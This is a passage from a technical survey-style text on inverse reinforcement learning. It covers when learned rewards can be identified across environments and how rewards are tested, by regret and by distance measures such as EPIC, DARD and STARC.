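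Suppose an outcome D, which none of the tests include, is truly worth −1,000, but the learned reward gives it 20. D doesn't affect any test result, however many gambles on A, B and C the tester adds. In an environment where the agent can reach D, it goes there, with a regret of 1,010. The tester can add an environment with D in it, but any real task has more possible outcomes than anyone can set up in advance. Even when a finite set of tests leaves little uncertainty about the outcomes it covers, it can leave unlimited uncertainty about the rest.

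### Choosing the tasks

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats rewards that differ only in their units or by a constant as equivalent, since no experiment can distinguish them and there is no need to. Using more environments can distinguish rewards that differ in other ways, because each environment rules out rewards that don't fit the behaviour seen there.

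This can be very quick if the experimenter can choose the tasks freely. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person with a fixed reward for each state, between −1 and 1, who performs a series of tasks. Each task adds its own known bonus or penalty. In every state, the person can stay put or move to a reference state worth 0. If they stay despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to them. Each task halves the range of possible values, as the gambles did for B, and does so for all states at once because the person shows what they would do in each. Seven tasks are enough to find every value to within 0.01, however many states there are.

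The result is much weaker if somebody else chooses the tasks. The agent then proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent makes a mistake, meaning that the policy's regret exceeds a tolerance. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the number of mistakes. For a reward with ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to the number of unknowns.

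We can't tell from the limit when the mistakes will happen. An agent that succeeds 500 times in a row may have been given 500 similar tasks and could still make mistakes on different ones. If no possible task could lead it to make another mistake, its reward would have to be correct to within the tolerance, but a run of successes can't show that no such task exists.

### How a second environment separates rewards

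*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that two environments can be enough even when the tester can't freely choose the tasks. For example, in the hall with two doors, let x be the reward for choosing the left door minus the reward for choosing the right one. Let y be the extra value, after discounting, of ending up in the goal room instead of the empty one. Under the true reward, x is 0 and y is 9.

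Suppose the expert chooses doors according to the Boltzmann formula, so that its action probabilities show how much better one door is than the other. With the goal room on the left, the left door's advantage is x + y = 9. After the rooms swap places, its advantage is x − y = −9. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 9. The entangled reward, with x = 9 and y = 0, fits the original hall but wrongly predicts that the expert will keep going left after the swap.

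Even together, the two versions don't show how the hall itself compares with the rooms. Testing that would require an environment where the agent can wait in the hall.

A potential can differ from one environment to the next, and this gives a general test for whether two environments leave anything open. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second. Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this into a calculation in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Write T₁ and T₂ for the tables of transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action, and I for the table that simply records the current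 state. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank [I − γ₁T₁, I − γ₂T₂] = 2 × number of states − 1

The rank counts the potentials that have independent effects. One is always missing, because a constant potential shifts every reward equally in both environments.

This condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, and all had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often moves went in an unintended direction was enough. Watching two experts with different discount factors in the same grid also worked.

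These results assume that the experts share the same reward and follow the formula exactly, and that the observer knows their action probabilities and the dynamics. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, each environment reveals at most an average reward for each action, and two environments are generally too few.

Real people may not fit the formula at all. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people are sensitive to risk and don't discount the future as the standard model assumes, and most methods ignore both tendencies. Observing people in more environments doesn't necessarily correct the resulting errors, because the observer may misread their behaviour in all of them.

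### What no number of experts reveals

Some features of an environment change regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a learned reward wrongly gives a delivery robot 5 extra points whenever it rains. The robot can't affect the weather, so every policy gets the same bonus on average and the error never changes the robot's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that when such a feature exists, no number of experts can determine the reward, even if the feature behaves differently in each environment.

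The error is harmless as long as the robot cannot control the rain. If someone uses the same reward for a greenhouse robot that controls the sprinklers, and the reward counts sprinklers as rain, the robot may leave them on.

A reward can therefore be good enough for a new environment without being fully determined. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from experts in two environments is guaranteed to produce good behaviour in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. Four experts, each with a different mix of winds, were enough to train an optimal policy for a new mix. Further experts added no information, even though the reward was still ambiguous.

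The same was true in a model of a company deciding how much to invest. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward. Even so, two experts in fairly calm markets, with volatility settings of 0.02 and 0.04, were enough to predict the best behaviour at a setting of 0.6.

### Environments that are barely different

The rank condition is either met or not, but real demonstrations are limited and the learned reward fits them only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that in that case a reward can meet the condition and still be completely wrong.

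One example has a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect. In another, a single action in the bad state has a slight effect. The expert in each environment chooses almost at random because there is almost nothing to gain. The opposite of the true reward therefore fits the experts' behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does, although the two environments meet the rank condition. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to leave the good state, the reversed reward encourages it to leave.

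The authors replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how much two environments differ in the errors they would hide. Suppose both experts come within ε of the best possible return under the learned reward. The regret of a policy trained on that reward is then, under any dynamics, at most

ε / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

where c depends on the problem. At an angle of 60 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.25. At 6 degrees it is 0.0027, which makes the guarantee about 91 times weaker.

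Even with a large angle, the guarantee is of little practical use. With the usual bonus for varied choices set to an ordinary strength, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say it is an open question when they can be improved.

Their experiment supports the general idea better than the numbers do. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested the rewards with a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had switched directions. The rewards transferred better when the winds during learning were stronger, which made their effects differ more.

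Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert works in environments close enough to the original. They consider only rewards of limited size that don't depend on the next state, and they measure closeness by the largest difference between the environments' hidden errors. These conditions are why their result doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's result that changing the dynamics in just one state can make rewards disagree completely.

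### Learning in several environments and testing in several

Most of this theory is about learning a reward from experts in several environments, whereas a tester wants to know whether a finished reward is right. The negative results still apply directly to testing. If a wrong reward fits the experts' behaviour in every environment in a set, policies trained on it will behave correctly in all of them, so no test within the set will reveal the error.

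The positive results carry over only in part. Suppose a learned reward scores the rooms in the hall correctly but adds 8 points for choosing the left door:

| Where the doors lead | True value, left and right | Learned value, left and right | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the goal room, right to the empty room | 9 and 0 | 17 and 0 | 0 |
| Left to the empty room, right to the goal room | 0 and 9 | 8 and 9 | 0 |
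| To the goal room with probability 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right | 2.7 and 6.3 | 10.7 and 6.3 | 3.6 |

The two halls that were enough to learn the correct values from an expert are not enough to test this reward by its regret. The expert's probabilities gave exact values, but a policy trained for the highest return shows only which door has the higher score. If the trained policy followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it would choose the wrong door after the swap 27% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward would do so about once in 8,000 runs, so the tester would soon notice the difference.

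For agents with a bonus for varied choices, the guarantee from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extends to testing. Their proof uses a lemma that relates regret to the distance between two rewards, and the lemma holds whichever of the two is the true reward. If policies trained on a learned reward have low enough regret in two sufficiently different environments, policies trained on it must have low regret in every environment. This requires an optimiser that finds the best policy and a measure of regret that includes the bonus. The constants are also so large that the regret would have to be far smaller than anyone could measure from a reasonable number of rollouts.

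Amin and colleagues' limit on mistakes depends on the agent correcting its reward after every mistake, so it does not apply to a frozen reward, which can keep failing in the same way indefinitely. If researchers use a failed test to improve the reward, they need a new environment for the next test, because they have already learned from the old one.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how a person could test any agent's alignment, as with a driving test, using as few questions as possible. It proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify an agent's alignment across infinitely many environments. Such a guarantee needs assumptions that connect the untested environments to the questions, and the tests on A, B and C don't provide such a connection to D.

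### Choosing environments to learn from

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it matters which environments the expert works in. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed choosing environments where the current learned reward is likely to do worst. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues developed a less demanding method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It first takes the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

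They judge the result by *worst-case suboptimality*, which is the largest regret over all the environments. For each environment, they train a policy on the learned reward and calculate its regret under the true reward, including the bonus for varied choices.

Their theorem for new environments splits the regret into two parts:

regret in a new environment ≤ (a term that shrinks as 1/N) + (a bias that stays)

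Here N is the total number of demonstrations, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The shrinking term comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in at least one of the available environments, like the uncertainty about B, which more gambles reduce. The bias comes from parts that matter in the new environment but in none of the available ones, like the value of D. Only a different set of environments can reduce this bias. More demonstrations don't, and neither does a better way of choosing among the same environments.

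For their main experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 environments it had not seen. In a "uniformly diverse" set, all the environments differ from one another to a similar degree. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some are nearly redundant and others are very unusual. The scores are worst-case suboptimality multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs:

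| How the method learned | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after taking environments in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

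In the uniformly diverse set, learning in several environments mattered much more than actively selecting among them. Learning in one environment gave a worst-case regret about six times as high as learning in all ten, while active selection improved on taking turns by only 9%. In the arbitrarily diverse set, active selection improved on taking turns by 36%. The best scores came from active selection without the initial round of turns, a version the theorem doesn't cover.

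The rewards learned in one environment also did worse than plain copying. These results show that a reward learned from a single environment's data does not always transfer better than a policy, even though it is supposed to.

### Mazes without a solution

Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active selection from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

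A maze with no reachable goal could also be a useful test, but only if the judge looks at rollouts as well as returns. Every policy gets the same true return in such a maze, so the regret is always zero. But if the trained agent heads straight for one square and stays there, the learned reward probably scores that square too high. This could expose an error like the false goal in Gleave and colleagues' maze, especially one too small to draw an agent away from a goal it can reach.

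### Errors that pass from one environment to another

Even when there is enough information to determine a reward, estimation errors remain, and the new environment may magnify them. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how this happens when demonstrations come from one environment and the policy is for another. Because several rewards can explain demonstrations from a single environment, they assume that the reward for one reference action is known in every state. Their results therefore cover only the errors that remain once this ambiguity is resolved.

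The usual method learns the reward first and then treats it as correct when training the new policy. Errors in the estimated dynamics of the original and new environments affect the result, as does any misfit that remains when reward learning ends. Hao and colleagues propose solving for the reward and the new policy together. Errors in the dynamics still matter, but small misfits in the reward no longer have a direct, proportional effect on the values calculated for the new environment.

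They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The new environment differed in how patients responded, in the discount and in how strongly the policy favoured better actions. With 2,500 simulated patient histories from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, the results at the lowest of three temperature settings were:

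| Method | Squared error of state values | Squared error of the reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward first, then policy | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Both together | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Both together, as a correction to the first method | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

Solving both together reduced the error in the state values by 92% but regret by less than 2%. The correction method had more than three times the reward error of the usual method, yet its regret was slightly lower. Hao and colleagues trace the reward error to poor estimates for the no-treatment option, which is their reference choice and so affects every other reward they recover. Regret in the new environment barely reflected these differences, so a tester relying on it would have judged the three rewards about equally good.

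### Average and worst-case results

Researchers who test in many environments must decide how to combine the results. Suppose one reward has a regret of 1 in each of 1,000 environments, and another has a regret of 0 in 999 of them and 1,000 in the last. Both have an average regret of 1, but the worst case is 1 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The average is a reasonable summary if the environments occur as often in deployment as in the test and an occasional severe failure is tolerable. If one failure could be catastrophic, the worst case matters more.

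A worst-case score covers only the environments in the test. Adding environments can raise the score but never lower it, so scores from different sets of environments are hard to compare. Villin and colleagues made their comparison fair by testing all methods on new dynamics after the same number of demonstrations. However, the worst of 1,000 random environments may still be much milder than the worst possible one.

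If a reward passes in 20 environments drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 14% of environments of that kind. If it passes in 1,000, the bound falls to 0.3%. The bound doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are, and it doesn't apply to environments that the sampling procedure would never produce.

For either summary, regret is a better measure than return, because the lowest return in a set may simply come from the hardest environment.

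### From small environments to large ones

Almost all of these results come from small environments. Villin and colleagues' environments had at most 49 states, and the largest that Rolland and colleagues used had 400. At this size, researchers can list every transition probability and calculate the best policy, so optimiser errors don't affect the result.

In larger environments, people have to estimate the dynamics, and random errors in the estimates can make two identical environments appear to differ. The pair can then satisfy the rank condition when it shouldn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version, which requires the difference to be larger than the errors could explain. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They suggest taking the features from the last layer of a neural network, but leave this for future work.

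Testing is also slow, since every environment needs its own trained policy. Gleave and colleagues needed 16 minutes to train a policy to move an object along a line. At that rate, one training run in each of 1,000 environments would take more than 11 days on one machine, and training a control policy for each would double that. Outside benchmarks, people would also have to watch and judge the rollouts from every environment.

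## Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training and judging a policy in every environment is slow, and the results don't separate errors in the reward from failures in training. Benchmarks provide the ground-truth reward, so a researcher can instead calculate how far the learned reward is from it without training a policy.

A useful measure of the difference between two rewards has to ignore positive scaling and potential shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), which never change the best policies, and respond to other differences. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't do this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large number makes the difference huge without changing how the reward ranks policies, while a reward and its exact opposite look almost identical if both are multiplied by a tiny number. Gleave and colleagues proposed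 what they believe was the first suitable measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

### How EPIC works

The first step converts each reward R into a standard form C(R) from which all potential shaping has gone:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of state s by 1, the first term and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average from the first term, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ cancels changes in the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

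The second step takes a set of transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards on them, and converts it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The *coverage distribution* is the set of transitions with their weights. The distance is 0 if the standardised rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. For example, the one-legged robot Hopper's rewards for running and for backflips are about 0.71 apart.

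Take an invented shuttle that carries loads from a left station to a right one. At each step it can cross or stay where it is, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 10 for every crossing from left to right. One alternative adds potential shaping with Φ = 10 for the right station, and another pays 10 for waiting on the left. Each cell shows the reward before and after the first step of EPIC, with all four moves equally likely:

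| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 → −2.75 | 0 → −2.75 | 10 → 7.25 |
| Left to right | 10 → 2.75 | 19 → 2.75 | 0 → −7.25 |
| Right to left | 0 → 2.25 | −10 → 2.25 | 0 → 2.25 |
| Right to right | 0 → −2.25 | −1 → −2.25 | 0 → −2.25 |

Under the true reward, moves from the left station earn 5 on average, moves from the right earn 0, and the average over all moves is 2.5. The standard form of the reward for a delivery is therefore 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75. The shaped reward has different values but the same standard form, so its distance from the true reward is 0. The reward for waiting has a correlation of −0.55 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.88.

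A simpler idea is to correlate the returns of rollouts. Ibarz and colleagues had plotted learned against true reward this way for their Atari games. But shaping changes a rollout's return by an amount that depends on where it starts, so random starting states can lower the correlation between equivalent rewards. Gleave and colleagues show this with two equivalent rewards for moving an object along a line. The EPIC distance between them was below 0.001, while the distance based on returns was 0.56. A third method, which uses gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent version of one reward, gave 0.58 because the search didn't find that version.

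EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to any third reward. This helps when the ground truth takes a lot of work to evaluate, for instance because people have to supply it. A benchmark's creators can construct a good substitute once, and if it is within 0.05 of the ground truth, any learned reward within 0.1 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the ground truth.

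### A guarantee for untested environments

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy under the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward, and K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents will do. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's weight must be at least the probability that the best policy under either reward makes that transition. If one of these policies makes a transition with zero weight, no K is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

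The bound depends on the dynamics only through K. A uniform distribution over every combination of state, action and next state satisfies the condition whatever the dynamics are, so the bound, unlike a rollout score, also covers environments that nobody has tested.

But the bound is very loose. With nine states and five actions there are 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 combinations, so K can be as large as 405. With K = 405 and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance and the reward's size by 16 × 405 × 100 = 648,000. If every reward is 1 or −1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. The bound improves on that only if the distance is below about 0.0003.

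Leaving out impossible transitions makes the bound tighter. If this small environment is deterministic, only 45 transitions can occur, and the factor falls to 72,000. But the guarantee then no longer covers dynamics that allow other transitions.

The shuttle example shows that a small distance can go with a large regret. A learned reward of 10 for the return trip, from right to left, has an EPIC distance of only 0.10 from the true reward. This small distance is reasonable as long as the shuttle can go both ways, because it has to return after every delivery. If the way back is permanently blocked, one delivery still earns 10 under the true reward, but nothing the shuttle does earns anything under the learned reward, so it may as well stay on the left. Its regret is then 10, the most it could have earned, which is still within the bound.

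The theorem establishes that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in every environment that meets the coverage condition. Experiments are needed to tell whether distances of an ordinary size predict anything.

### Distances in the maze, and Mirage

Gleave and colleagues calculated EPIC distances for the rewards in their maze experiment, using transitions from the training maze only. They drew the transitions from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two at random moments.

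| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances predict the training results well. The two rewards closest to the true reward produced good policies in both the original and the changed maze, and the other two produced bad ones in both. The order is the same in all three columns. Smaller differences in distance are less reliable predictors, since the reward from comparisons is further from the true reward than the regression reward is but produced better policies in the changed maze. These results also cover only one task and four learned rewards.

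Mirage, the reward with a false goal at a distant spot behind the wall, ruined the policies trained on it. Yet with random or expert data, it appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The expert never goes near the false goal, so on expert data Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. The error shows up only with a mixture of expert and random actions, because the expert actions take the agent around the wall and the random actions then take it away from the true goal.

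Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately strange coverage distributions, such as physically impossible jumps and random movement inside a tiny square that excluded the goal. Mirage had the smallest distance to the true reward under all four. In the tiny square, its distance was 0.00003, compared with 0.705 for the regression reward, which had trained nearly ideal policies. Overall, Mirage appeared to be the best reward on six of the seven sets of transitions, although it was the most misleading.

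The main weakness of rollouts is that they reveal nothing about places the trained policy doesn't go. Mirage shows that direct comparison has a similar weakness, since EPIC reveals nothing about transitions missing from its data, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. The rollout method was the better test for this error because PPO found where it was. The mixture worked because of the maze's layout, and the researchers already knew where the error was. Someone checking an unfamiliar reward would not know whether their data covered its errors.

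Mirage doesn't contradict the regret bound. If one random transition in 100,000 is at the false goal, K must be around 100,000, because the best policy under Mirage goes there and stays. The bound is then useless. This can't be seen from the small distance, and calculating K requires the policy that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. One warning sign was the wide confidence interval. With random data, the 95% interval for Mirage's distance ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. Mirage's estimate depended on a few samples that happened to land near the false goal.

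### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it scores transitions such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. No learned reward has seen data like this, and its scores there may be meaningless. Wulfe and colleagues argue that these scores can ruin the comparison. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes only the way the first step draws the next states:

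C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ one that it could reach from s′, according to a model of the dynamics. Shaping still cancels. The last term's transitions from S′ to S″ may not be quite possible, but they are much closer to real transitions than random pairs of states are.

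One of the tests used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. With data from random actions, the results were:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression on randomly paired states | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

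Policies trained on the ground-truth reward scored 82.4. EPIC places the reward learned from comparisons closer to the ground truth than the regression reward is, although policies trained on the comparison reward did far worse. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflects how much the policies differed. The third row supports the explanation. Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression reward on the same sort of impossible transitions that EPIC uses, and its EPIC distance fell to a sixth of its earlier value.

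The effect was larger in their other task, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The regression reward's EPIC distance was 0.69, close to the value for unrelated rewards, although policies trained on it were better than those trained on the ground truth. Its DARD distance was 0.028. The researchers had chosen inputs for the reward network that made it prone to errors on impossible transitions, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

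Whether a reward's errors on impossible transitions matter depends on how much the dynamics may change. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that is correct for all possible transitions and random for impossible ones. Its DARD distance from the true reward is 0, while its EPIC distance is 0.529 for the robot arm. DARD is right if the dynamics stay the same, but EPIC's large distance is justified if some of the impossible transitions become possible in deployment, as Wulfe and colleagues concede. They recommend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

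DARD also works poorly when all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, such as when a robot takes very short steps and is rewarded for getting closer to a goal. After DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions, little may remain except noise. This happened in the maze task that Gleave and colleagues used.

### STARC, and bounds on both sides

Skalse and colleagues take the dependence on dynamics further. As the two rewards for the slippery floor showed, rewards that give every action the same average are interchangeable in that environment. EPIC and DARD can still put a distance between them. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that removes this difference along with shaping and scale. One version first calculates

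c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from s of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result tells how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy usually does in that state. STARC then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. That distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

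The theory concerns pairs of policies. Suppose the learned reward scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The loss from switching to π₂ is the true return of π₁ minus that of π₂, and

loss ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

for every such pair, while for at least one such pair

loss ≥ L × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

The constants U and L depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. Unlike the EPIC bound, the first inequality also applies to an optimiser that stops long before it finds the best policy. The second inequality ensures that a large distance reflects a real disagreement between the rewards about some policies.

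That disagreement may not affect the trained policy. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the learned reward ranks C above B, but the trained agent still goes to A and has no regret. The STARC distance is still positive, because an agent that could improve on B under the learned reward only by moving to C would lose 6 in true reward.

EPIC lacks both guarantees. Skalse and colleagues give an example of two reward functions that are nonzero only for one action in one state. One gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small positive reward if it moves to another, and the other function swaps these values. Under any dynamics, the return depends on how often the agent takes that action, so both functions rank all policies the same way, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

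The opposite failure is more worrying. Suppose two rewards agree on many impossible transitions, with values such as 100 and −100, but assign opposite values, 1 or −1, to the few possible ones. The large values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. EPIC's bound on the loss still holds because it grows with the size of the true reward, including the values for transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues reasonably object that a loss should be measured relative to what the agent could have gained.

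Researchers compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. It also depended on the formula for the reward's size. A different formula raised the correlation to 0.873 for STARC, and one combination of formulas lowered it to 0.052 for EPIC. The researchers always computed STARC with the dynamics of the environment in which they measured regret, so the experiment doesn't test how well any of the measures predicts regret when the dynamics change.

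STARC is also harder to calculate in large environments. For the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward, which should be at 0, came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, false target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but 0.90 is too far from 0 to show that the shaped reward is equivalent to the true one.

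### What happens when the dynamics change

The three measures differ in how much they depend on one environment:

| Measure | Use of the dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | None in the formula, though the coverage data may come from one environment | Limits regret under any dynamics that the data cover |
| DARD | Draws next states from a model | No proven limit on regret |
| STARC | Averages over the actual next states | Limits the loss from both sides, for these dynamics only |

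The two rewards for the slippery floor have a STARC distance of 0 on that floor and the largest possible distance on a floor with good grip. Both results are correct, but a tester who calculated only the first would not learn that the rewards differ on a floor with good grip.

A much smaller change can be enough. In Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the question is what happens when a method learns a reward from behaviour while assuming slightly wrong dynamics. However small the mistake, they prove, the method can't guarantee a STARC distance from the true reward below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their proof uses pairs of rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics and far apart under another. A similar result holds for a slightly wrong discount. A distance of zero in a simulator is therefore no guarantee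 for a real robot whose brakes or joints behave a little differently. (As with other worst-case results, the rewards in the proof may be unlike those that a network would normally learn.)

Skalse and colleagues don't see the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, because a tester can recalculate the distance from sampled transitions in the new environment, without knowing the exact transition probabilities. This works for someone who has access to the deployment environment, and it avoids training a new policy there. It doesn't help someone who publishes a reward for use in environments they haven't seen. They have to choose between EPIC, which covers many environments loosely, and STARC, calculated for a list of environments that may not include the right one.

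### Measures that need no ground truth

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to measure a distance from, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another. If methods that use different techniques or data produce similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. The inference is weaker if the methods share a limitation, such as demonstrations that all come from the same few roads.

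Another approach is to compare the reward's judgments with a person's. Muslimani and colleagues introduced the *trajectory alignment coefficient* for this purpose in 2025. A person ranks some rollouts, or sets of rollouts, from best to worst, and the coefficient measures how closely the learned reward's returns reproduce that ranking. It is a rank correlation, of which a common form is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

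Suppose a person ranks four drives: a quick safe trip, a slow safe trip, staying parked, and a crash halfway. A reward's score is the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total of six. A reward that ranks the crash above staying parked but orders the other five pairs correctly scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Knox and colleagues applied a version of this test to published driving rewards, using a single pair.

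The example also shows a weakness. Confusing the two safe trips would count against the learned reward as much as preferring the crash, so the person's choice of rollouts matters. Ranking sets of rollouts adds information about how much better one outcome is than another. With A, B and C, a person could compare a set in which the agent always reaches B with a set in which half the rollouts reach A and half reach C. This would expose the learned reward that scores B too low, which ranking single outcomes would miss.

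In a small study, Muslimani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning practitioners were better at choosing rewards that trained good policies when they could see the coefficient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 500 rollouts uses the same idea, but takes the correct ranking from the ground-truth reward. The same rankings can test any number of rewards, but if none of the rollouts goes near Mirage's false goal, Mirage gets a perfect score.

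Wang and colleagues' measure, PPAC, also doesn't need a person to rank the policies. It compares the learned reward's ordering of the policies with one that their method produces automatically. This is useful when human judgments are scarce, but the result depends on the automatic ordering being right, because a reward can agree perfectly with a wrong ordering.

### Looking inside the reward network

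All the measures so far use only a reward's outputs. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell studied how reward networks compute those outputs, using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found that some rewards relied on incidental features of the training environment, which suggests that the rewards would fail if those features changed. Saliency maps can therefore point to a failure before anyone has built the environment where it happens. However, the maps often highlighted changes in the output that had no bearing on behaviour, and the researchers concluded that interpreting rewards may require different tools from interpreting policies. Gleave and colleagues propose combining inspection with EPIC. If inspection shows that one reward is sound, a small EPIC distance between it and another reward is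 some evidence that the other is sound too.

### Using distances together with rollouts

The distance between the learned and true rewards can help explain a bad rollout score. If that distance is very small on broad data and the policy still does badly, the optimiser is the more likely cause, and a researcher can try a different one before collecting more human data. The distance also reveals errors that did not affect the trained policy's behaviour, such as the difference between Path and Cliff when the agent never slips.

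The EPIC bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the behaviour of the best policies under both rewards. A tester who has already trained a policy on the learned reward can therefore improve the distance by adding transitions from the policy's rollouts to the coverage data. For Mirage, this would have put plenty of weight on the false goal without the tester having to guess where the error was.

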